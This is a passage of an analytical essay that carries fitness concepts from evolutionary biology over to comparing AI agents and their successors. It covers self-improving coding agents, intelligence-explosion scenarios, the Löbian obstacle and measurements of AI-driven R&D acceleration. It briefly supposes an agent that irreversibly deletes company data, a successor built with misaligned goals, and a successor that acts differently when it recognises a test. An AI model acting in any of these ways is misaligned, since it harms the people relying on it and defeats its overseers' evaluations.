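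A simple version of this repair doesn't fix the comparison. If we count an extinct line as having 0.01 members, its logarithm is about −4.6, and dividing that by an ever larger t brings it to zero. The few lines that survive grow too slowly to change the result. The rival then has an F of 1, the same as the organism that is certain to have one offspring. The probabilities themselves clearly show that the two have different prospects, so this isn't a problem for the propensity interpretation, but the formula doesn't summarize those probabilities as well as Pence and Ramsey suggest.

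The second condition is that a stationary random process generates the probabilities. Good and bad years can come in any order, but the overall pattern of probabilities must stay the same over time. Pence and Ramsey take this to exclude chaotic populations, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different population sizes later. The third condition, that the logarithmic moment of the growth rate is bounded, is purely technical and keeps the average finite.

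Together the conditions imply that selection is density independent, meaning that an organism's prospects don't depend on how crowded its population is. The summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly lists density-dependent selection among the assumptions.

The mistake matters because density independence is a severe restriction. Smith and colleagues point out that crowding limits every biological population. If a line can never have more than a million members, the logarithm of its size can't exceed 13.8, and dividing that by t gives at most zero in the limit as t grows without bound. F is then at most 1 for every organism in that environment. Pence and Ramsey acknowledge the restriction and say that their formula doesn't cover every case. They point to more advanced models from the field of adaptive dynamics that allow for both crowding and chaos.

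### Objections to looking so far ahead

In 1990, Brandon objected to any long-term definition of fitness. Natural selection works through the births and deaths of each generation and has no foresight, so it can't respond to what will happen in a thousand years. Sober answers that a long-term probability implies no more foresight than a short-term one. Pence and Ramsey compare fitness to the half-life of uranium. We define the half-life by what will probably happen over a long time, but the uranium decays now because of its present state.

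Ramsey had raised another objection in earlier work. In a species with two sexes, an organism shares half its genes with its offspring, a quarter with its grandoffspring and about a thousandth with its descendants ten generations later. It seems odd for its fitness to depend on descendants so unlike it. He and Pence reply that being a descendant doesn't come in degrees, and that two ancestors can have very different numbers of descendants even if they are equally distantly related to them. This is a fair answer if fitness is about the size of an organism's line, but it is less convincing if we want to know whether the organism's own traits were useful, because mutation gradually removes the ancestor's influence.

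A third objection is that biologists choose a time scale to suit their questions, so none is the correct one. Sober illustrates this with two babies. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of reaching 20 and, if it does, a 60% chance of reaching 60. For the second, the chances are 90% and 80%. The first is more likely to reach 20, but the second is more likely to reach 60, by 72% to 57%. Which baby has the better prospects therefore depends on the age considered. Pence and Ramsey largely agree, and say that biologists can use short-term measures when they need them. They want a long-term measure for general statements about natural selection, which have to hold for every population.

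Any particular long interval is also hard to defend. In 1953 the biologist J.M. Thoday proposed measuring fitness by the probability that a line will survive for a hundred million years. Pence and Ramsey ask why an event just before that cutoff should count when one just after it doesn't. In 1984 William Cooper proposed using the expected time to extinction, which needs no cutoff. But Abrams points out that a type could have a very long expected time because of a tiny chance of lasting trillions of years, even if a rival would probably outlast it over any period we care about.

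### Long-term chances from short-term ones

Abrams has a fuller answer to Brandon. He argues that the probabilities for a single generation already determine the probabilities for later ones. If a population contains three organisms of type A and two of type B, each possible next generation has a certain probability, and each of those populations has its own probabilities for the generation after. The chance of going from state i to state k in two generations is

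Pr₂(k | i) = Σ Pr₁(k | j) × Pr₁(j | i)

where the sum runs over every state j that the population might pass through on the way.

For example, the line of the organism that has either no offspring or two ends in the first generation with a probability of 0.5. If the organism has two offspring, both fail to breed with a probability of 0.25. The probability that the line has ended by the second generation is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. We could calculate this probability for any later generation without any new facts about the organism.

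Some behaviour, such as improving a burrow that later generations will use, affects grandoffspring without changing the number of offspring. To cover such cases, Abrams bases fitness on the probabilities of all kinds of events in an organism's life, including what it does to its surroundings. These probabilities can change from one generation to the next, as long as the earlier situation fixes the chances of each change.

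He then defines fitness relative to an interval. Type A is fitter than type B over an interval if A is more likely than B to have the larger increase in population share by the end. The definition uses no logarithms or infinite limits. The organism with one certain offspring and its rival are equally fit over one generation, since each has an even chance of coming out ahead. Over ten generations the first is fitter, because the rival's line has an 86% chance of dying out by then. Abrams also describes a type that spreads quickly for a long time, uses up a resource it needs, and dies out. That type may be fitter over a shorter interval and less fit over a longer one.

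The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane had worked out an important case of this kind in 1927, building on work by R.A. Fisher. He wanted to know how likely a new beneficial mutation is to survive. Suppose organisms in a large population have one offspring each on average, and a mutant has 1 + s. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains the method. Let x be the probability that the mutant's line eventually dies out. If the mutant has i offspring, all of their lines die out with probability xⁱ. Adding up the cases gives

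x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

where pᵢ is the probability of having exactly i offspring. One solution is always x = 1, but if s is positive there is a smaller one, and that is the true probability of loss. (The French mathematician I.J. Bienaymé had found the same rule in 1845 while studying how family names die out.)

Haldane assumed that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events. If u = 1 − x is the chance of survival, the equation becomes

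1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u)

When u and s are small, taking logarithms gives approximately u + u²/2 = (1 + s)u, so u is about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of surviving.

With a 10% advantage, the rule gives 20% and the exact answer is 17.6%. Charlesworth notes that students are often surprised that such a useful mutation is lost about 80% of the time. A third of these mutants have no offspring. The rule fails for large advantages, since 2s would exceed 1 for any advantage above 50%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations with 200,000 trials for each value of s in a population of 250,000. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew.

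Haldane's result supports Abrams, because it derives a fact about the indefinite future from the chances of having different numbers of offspring in one generation. The derivation depends on the whole distribution, not just the average. According to Smith and colleagues, the general formula for a mutant's chances is 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring, so doubling the variance halves those chances.

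Their work also shows that two long-term measures can disagree, so even when we look further ahead, we still need to decide what we want to predict. In one of their models, a plant's seeds can either sprout or stay dormant in the soil, and every plant that sprouts in a drought year fails to reproduce, so keeping some seeds dormant protects the line. But the share of sprouting seeds that gives the fastest long-run growth is higher than the share that gives a new type the best chance of taking over the population.

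### A game with a die and two coins

Abrams's approach gives the probabilities of different futures, but a single average of those futures can be a poor prediction. Doulcier and colleagues explain why with a game played with a die and two biased coins. The red coin nearly always lands heads and the blue one nearly always lands tails, say 90% of the time in each case. A player who has bet on heads scores a point whenever the coin lands heads.

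In the first version, the players roll the die before every toss. They toss the red coin if the number is even and the blue one if it is odd. The heads player can expect half a point per round, and after many rounds the average score will almost certainly be close to 0.5, whichever coin was tossed first.

The average approaches 0.5 even if the rounds aren't independent. If the players keep the same coin until they roll a six and then switch to the other, long runs with one colour are common, but each coin still gets about half the rounds in the end.

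In the second version, the players cast the die once, before the first round, and use the same coin for the whole game. The heads player's average now approaches either 0.9 or 0.1. The average over a thousand separate games would be close to 0.5, but that wouldn't help someone playing one game.

The game represents the peppered moths. Coin colour stands for bark colour, and the die stands for whatever decides whether someone builds a factory nearby. If factories open and close repeatedly, a moth's average success over both kinds of forest predicts how its line will do in the long run. If one factory opens and blackens the trees for good, the average still includes a pale forest that the moths will never live in again.

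Suppose a population of pale moths grows by 20% a year in a pale forest and shrinks by 20% a year in a dark one. If the forest is equally likely to be pale or dark each year, the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors is √(1.2 × 0.8), or about 0.98, and 1,000 moths will typically decline to about 665 after twenty years. If chance instead fixes the colour permanently at the start, Pence and Ramsey's formula, applied mechanically, still gives 0.98, but the population will either grow to about 38,000 or shrink to about 12 over the same period.

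Doulcier and colleagues think that many real changes are close to irreversible, and that organisms cause some of them. When people clear a rainforest, the ferns that grew in its shade do badly and pioneer weeds do well. The weeds help form new soil, which eventually lets the ferns return. We can compare ferns and weeds fairly only over a period that includes many clearings and regrowths. Other changes take far longer to reverse, if they reverse at all. About 2.4 billion years ago, for example, bacteria began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen.

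Doulcier and colleagues recommend an intermediate interval, long enough for conditions to recur but short enough to ignore mutation. An interval long enough for everything to reverse would be too long, because the descendants would have mutated beyond recognition by then.

### Agents whose actions have lasting effects

None of this work is about AI agents. Applying it to them is an inference, but it seems fairly safe because it depends only on actions having delayed or permanent effects.

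An AI agent can resemble Abrams's type that uses up its own resource. It might repair a company's software quickly by taking shortcuts, each of which makes the program harder to change. It would do well for a month or two, and then its own patches would keep it from making progress. As with Sober's babies, a more careful agent that starts slowly and keeps going can be both less competent over the first month and more competent over a year.

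Permanent damage is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a fast agent completes 20 repairs a week, but at the end of each week there is a 2% chance that it has deleted the company's data beyond recovery, which ends the project. A safe agent completes 15 repairs a week and never does this. After n weeks the fast agent's expected total is

20 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 0.02

| Length of project | Fast agent, expected repairs | Safe agent, repairs | Chance that the fast agent has deleted nothing |
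|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 78 | 60 | 92% |
| 26 weeks | 409 | 390 | 59% |
| 52 weeks | 650 | 780 | 35% |
| 104 weeks | 878 | 1,560 | 12% |

The fast agent has the higher expected total of repairs for the first 31 weeks, and the safe agent does after that. These totals count only repairs, though a company would presumably also care about its data. A four-week trial would most likely show the fast agent completing 80 repairs to the safe agent's 60, with no sign of trouble.

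The fast agent's expected total of 650 for a year is also a poor guide to any one project. The agent has a 36% chance of completing all 1,040 repairs (a deletion at the end of the last week would come too late to matter), and otherwise it will stop before finishing. A firm that runs a thousand separate projects can plan around the average, but a firm with one project is in the position of someone playing the second version of the coin game.

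Tests can hide this difference. Evaluators often start every task on a fresh copy of the test computer, so an agent that wrecks one copy loses only that task. This is like casting the die before every round. At the company, the same mistake affects everything the agent does afterwards.

Time horizons don't measure this either, because a short task can have lasting consequences. Deleting a database takes a few seconds.

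An infinite interval would be a bad choice for agents. Over an unlimited future, any agent with a constant risk of ending its project averages zero repairs a week, even if the risk is one in a million. An agent that made one repair a year with no risk would then rank above it. A better interval is the period for which people will rely on the agent, plus enough time for its mistakes to show. Optimization power needs a stated interval too, because an agent's score depends on when we look at the outcome. If the agent's own goal is to have as many repairs as possible by the end of the month, a collapse in the second month doesn't lower its score.

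Evaluators can avoid some of the waiting by running copies of an agent in parallel. They need about 149 weeks of the fast agent's work to have a 95% chance of seeing it delete data at least once. They could run one copy for almost three years, or 149 copies for a week. This works only because the risk is the same every week. If an agent's repairs gradually fill a disk that overflows in the tenth week, a million one-week trials will not reveal the problem, just as counting the offspring of a million flies will not reveal the grandchildless mutation.

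If biologists examine an organism's offspring and find that they are sterile, they don't have to wait another generation to learn that there will be no grandoffspring. Similarly, an engineer who reads the agent's repairs may notice that the disk is filling up. Inspecting what an agent leaves behind can reveal more about slow effects like this one than repeating a short test, if the engineer knows what to look for.

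## Comparing AI agents with each other and with their successors

Evaluators usually test agents one at a time. In use, agents may have to interact with other agents, and an agent's success can then depend on which others are present. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it varies with how common each type is in the population.

### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the game of hawks and doves, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price developed in the 1970s. Animals meet in pairs to compete for food worth 4 units. Two doves get 2 units each on average, but a dove retreats if its opponent attacks. A hawk always attacks, so it takes all 4 units from a dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other suffers an injury that costs it 10 units, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If p is the share of hawks in the population, the average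 payoffs are

hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

dove: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

If 10% of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 units and a dove 1.8. If 80% are hawks, a hawk averages −1.6 and a dove 0.4. Hawks therefore spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, until they make up 40% of the population and both types average 1.2. (In a population of doves alone, every animal would average 2.)

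AI agents that negotiate for companies could be in the same position. A tough agent gets excellent deals from accommodating ones, but if every company buys the tough agent, many talks will break down. We can make its competence definite by stating the mix of opponents, just as we state a bird's habitat. But the mix is unlikely to last, because companies copy whichever agent does well. Doulcier and colleagues think that this kind of feedback between organisms and the surroundings they help to create occurs throughout biology. It is much less of a problem for an agent that checks invoices on its own.

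### Agents that beat each other in a circle

Even with a fixed set of opponents, a single rating for each agent may not predict who beats whom. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives every player a rating R and predicts that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the curve from item response theory on a different scale, with an opponent in place of a test question. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of their matches. To match these results, the ratings would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are all equal and give each player a 50% chance of winning any match. If A and B play 800 matches and the other pairs play 100 each, the best-fitting ratings put A about 59 points above C, although C usually beats A.

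Male side-blotched lizards in California form a circle like this. Orange-throated males drive off blue-throated ones and take their mates. Blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against yellow-throated ones. Yellow-throated males sneak into the large territories of orange-throated ones.

Arena, a public leaderboard, gives language models Elo-style ratings based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models of four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, with Anthropic's at 1,503 and OpenAI's at 1,481. Under the rating formula, that 22-point gap means a 53% chance that a voter prefers Anthropic's model. With a gap this small, even a mild circular pattern (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) could lead voters to favor the lower-rated of two models when comparing them directly.

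Circles can also arise among agents that never meet. Suppose A completes 2, 4 or 9 repairs a day, B completes 1, 6 or 8, and C completes 3, 5 or 7, with each number equally likely. On any day, A has a 5/9 chance of completing more than B, B has a 5/9 chance of completing more than C, and C has a 5/9 chance of completing more than A. If these were numbers of offspring, the comparative definition of fitness from the 1970s would make A fitter than B, B fitter than C, and C fitter than A. Ranking by average can't produce a circle, and here all three averages are 5. The probabilities are definite in all these cases, so circles are a problem for rankings and not for the idea that competence is a propensity.

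### What counts as an agent's offspring

An agent can also be compared with its descendants. A copy is the nearest thing to biological offspring, but a million copies show only that an agent is popular. A developer can train an agent further, which produces a changed version of the same network. An agent can also help build a new model, by writing code or running experiments, without passing on any part of its own network. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company calls recursive self-improvement, but that AI has not reached that point.

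The analogy with heredity is closest in some experimental coding agents. They build on the idea of the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with an archive of one coding agent. In each round, it picks agents from the archive to modify their own code, and adds the modified versions if they run and can still edit code. Excluding agents that can't edit code is like leaving out sterile offspring, since they can't produce successors.

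*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses biological terms throughout. An agent's source code is its genotype, its test results are its phenotype, and the archive is a family tree. An agent can change its code after studying one of its failures or comparing its work on several tasks. It can also study how an agent from another branch handled the same task and adapt that agent's approach to its own code.

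Developers, or the search programs they write, can change an agent's successor to fix particular failures or to add a useful trait found in an unrelated agent. They also decide which agents have successors. Heredity in moths works differently, because moths don't choose their mutations to fix particular failures and can't pick up a useful trait by watching an unrelated moth.

A successor may not share the original agent's goals either. An agent that prefers cheap flights might help a travel company build a successor that prefers flights with high commissions. The successor could be extremely good at reaching its own goals while bringing about outcomes that the original agent ranks near the bottom.

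### Whether a successor's results should count

Building a better agent can be the best way to reach a goal. Suppose two agents each have a year to make as many repairs as possible. One makes 100 a week, or 5,200 in all. The other spends ten weeks building a successor that makes 200 a week, and the successor completes 8,400 in the remaining 42 weeks. It would be odd to call the second agent less competent because it made no repairs itself. Its optimization power includes the successor's 8,400 repairs, because optimization power is measured by the outcome at the end of the year, regardless of who did the work.

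An agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement, as Wang and colleagues found before building the Huxley–Gödel Machine in 2025. Their system, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), scores an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent G solved 35 of 50 tasks, and its two descendants solved 20 and 25 of 50. Agent H solved only 30, but its two descendants solved 40 and 42. H's clade succeeded in 112 of 150 attempts and G's in only 80, so the system would usually choose H to modify next. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

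The clade score is a search tool, though, and has flaws as a measure of competence. An excellent agent raises the score of every ancestor, including those that contributed little. In Liu and colleagues' version, agents are also more likely to face tasks that earlier agents failed, so their success rates aren't all based on the same mix of tasks.

A bigger objection is that an agent is only one of the causes of its results. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the agents rewrote only the code around a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and raised its score on a set of programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3%. Their final code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine's language models also stay frozen. Somebody else trained those models, and no agent in the family tree improved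 them.

There may be no correct way to divide the credit for a successor's improvement. Suppose a developer's next model would score 50 without an agent's help or extra computing power, 55 with only the agent's help, 60 with only the extra computing power, and 80 with both. The agent's help adds 5 points if we count it before the computing power and 20 if we count it after. We could average the two figures, but only as a convention.

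It seems better to treat building successors as one more kind of task. We could give two agents the same staff, data and computing power, and compare the successors they build. This measures a definite ability without dividing the credit for any one successor. It works well for immediate successors, but the starting agent's influence on more distant ones may fade.

### Scope and resolution

Doulcier and colleagues describe this fading for organisms as part of a trade-off between scope and resolution. A measure has broad scope if it averages over many environments, and high resolution if it can distinguish similar types.

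As in the coin game, a peppered moth's average success across dark and pale bark is a good predictor only over a period long enough for the bark to change colour many times.

Over such a long period, however, the moths mutate. If a moth has a 1% chance of differing in colour from its parent, and we ignore selection, the expected share of a pale moth's descendants that are pale after n generations is

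1/2 + (1 − 0.02)ⁿ/2

This is 91% after ten generations, 57% after a hundred, and almost exactly 50% after five hundred. A dark moth's descendants start out mostly dark and approach the same even mix. In the long run, both lines therefore grow at the same average rate, so the measure is the same for a pale moth as for a dark one.

This is why Doulcier and colleagues recommend an intermediate period, long enough that the population can reach every environment included in the average, but short enough that mutation doesn't turn the types we are comparing into each other. If we compared a mammal with a bacterium over a period long enough for even the atmosphere to change and change back, they would come out equally fit.

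For longer periods they recommend adaptive dynamics, a family of models that calculates whether a rare new type can spread under present conditions. After it spreads, the models update the conditions and repeat the calculation for the next type. Linking these short steps gives a long-term prediction without requiring a single fitness value for the whole history.

The trade-off is weaker for a single AI agent, because evaluators can store it unchanged and test it in as many environments as they like. But the trade-off applies again to an agent's line of successors. If a developer released a new version every three months while its customers' work followed a yearly cycle, no version would work through the whole cycle.

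But the moths' differences disappear because mutation occurs in both directions. Developers try not to bring back old faults, so the starting agent's influence doesn't have to fade. If better agents build better successors, a small early advantage could even grow.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The statistician I.J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that this depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement results when an AI uses its increased abilities to improve itself or build other AIs.

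He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. When k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and when k is above 1, it grows exponentially. The reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI:

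- In a "fizzle", k is well below 1 because each gain costs exponentially more work than the last. If w units of work produce log₂ w units of improvement, 1,000 units produce 9.97. Reinvesting those raises the result only to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. Any one AI contributes only a small part of all research, so growth speeds up gradually.
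- In an "explosion", k is far above 1 because an AI can improve its own algorithms and buy more hardware, which human brains could never do for themselves. Human evolution also offers some support, since later gains in intelligence don't seem to have needed exponentially more selection.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, 0.6% of the neutrons came late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that can rewrite its software in an afternoon could improve much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

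The same number would also determine whether a starting agent's influence fades. Suppose an agent has an 8-point advantage over a rival, and each point of advantage in one generation leads to k points in the next. If k is 0.5, the advantage shrinks to 1 point after three generations. If k is 1.1, it grows to about 21 points after ten. If k is exactly 1, the advantage stays at 8 points. This last case is roughly what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

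But k depends on the scale we use. In a simplified model from Liu and colleagues, an agent solves a task only if every feature the task requires is correct. Suppose an agent has 100 features, each task requires four, and each generation corrects ten faulty ones. If the first agent has 40 faulty features, the success rate rises from 13% to 24%, 41%, 66% and finally 100%. Progress is steady if we count correct features but accelerates if we count completed tasks. A claim about returns is therefore definite only after someone has chosen a scale and justified it. One candidate is the time an agent needs to build a successor of a stated quality.

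Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Trusting a successor that its builder can't predict

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't work out everything the successor will do. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play chess as well as it does. Even though you can't, you can predict that it will beat you. Researchers call this kind of reasoning about a more capable successor Vingean reflection, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write realistically about characters much cleverer than people.

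Predicting that a successor will succeed is reassuring only if it has the right goals. Theorists have therefore studied what a builder could prove about its successor. Suppose the builder takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same system of proof. The builder doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For each statement φ of the form "this action is safe", that means proving

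□φ → φ

where □φ means that the system can prove φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of this kind can prove □φ → φ, it can already prove φ. A builder that could prove the principle for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. If its system of proof is sound, it can't do this.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle. The builder can still trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so in the simplest version the chain of trusted successors eventually ends. Some ways of avoiding the obstacle lead to a different failure. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button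 itself. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had more success using probabilities instead of proofs. They described an algorithm for reasoning about mathematics that learns to trust its own later beliefs. But the result covers beliefs, not actions, and doesn't apply to a successor with a completely different design.

These theorems limit what a builder can prove about its successor, but they don't show that successors are untrustworthy. A builder can still test its successor, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tests give weaker assurance than a proof because they cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a successor that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

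### How developers compare generations

The simplest way to compare two generations is to give them the same test questions, but this stops working when the newer models get nearly everything right. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On the scale of item response theory, going from 98% to 99% is as large an improvement as going from 50% to 67%. On a test of 200 questions, though, the first improvement is only two more correct answers, which a couple of faulty questions could hide, while the second is 34.

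Researchers can link tests instead. If an old and a middle generation share one test, and the middle and a new generation share a harder one, researchers can compare the old and new generations through the middle one. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this with 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Errors build up with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 6 points.

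METR used Anthropic's own version of this index during eleven weeks at the company in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so the measured progress of one company's models depends partly on which other models are in the data.

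METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The 80% figure also assumes that AI's contribution can be separated from that of other causes, which is doubtful if each makes the other more useful.

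Another way to compare agents is by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to do particular jobs. If a model gives the word that comes next a probability of 1/8, its loss on that word is 3 bits. Developers can measure loss on the same text for models of any generation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of loss over time, a month after OpenAI published its own. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two agents with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in competence.

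A new generation of agents often has new tools as well as a new model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, changing only the code around the model raised performance from 50.8% to 93.3%, so a developer that upgrades both at once can easily give the model too much credit. Evaluators can avoid this by testing every combination of model and surrounding code, as in this made-up example.

| | Old tools | New tools |
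|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 70% |
| New model | 65% | 75% |

The new model does better with either set of tools, so we can call it better without choosing between them. If it had scored 45% with the old tools, we would have to say which tools we meant. We may also have to specify the computing time, because a new model that wins with an hour per task may lose with a minute.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much its models contribute to building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from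 less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Using models as raters makes it practical to assess a huge amount of work, but these raters may share blind spots with the model they are rating. If the rater changes between two surveys, the standards may change too. Two possible checks are to have people rate a sample of the same work and to have one fixed model rate the work from both surveys.

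Even a perfectly rated share would not measure competence directly. Managers decide what to delegate, so the share could rise because they trust Claude more, even if Claude has not improved. It could also rise without Claude replacing anyone. If people lead 100 projects and Claude leads another 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude leads 26% of the total. Still, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to explain without some improvement in what the company's models and tools can do together.

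### When "the successor is more competent" is a definite claim

Like any other comparison of agents, the claim needs shared goals, a stated mix of tasks, stated tools and budgets, and a date for looking at the results. We also have to say which other agents the two systems will meet.

Unless the successor dominates the older system, we also need to state how we weight the tasks and why. If building further successors is one of those tasks, we should give both systems the same help and say how many generations count.

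Even if each version of an agent beats the one before it, the latest may not beat the first. Suppose version 2 beats version 1 on the tests of 2025, and version 3 beats version 2 on the tests of 2026. This shows that version 3 beats version 1 only if both comparisons used the same conditions and a measure that can't rank versions in a circle. Developers usually drop old tests once models saturate them, so each version could beat its predecessor on the current tests while the latest was worse than the first at something nobody tests any more. Keeping a sample of old tasks in every new test, or running the old version on the new tests, would reveal such a decline.
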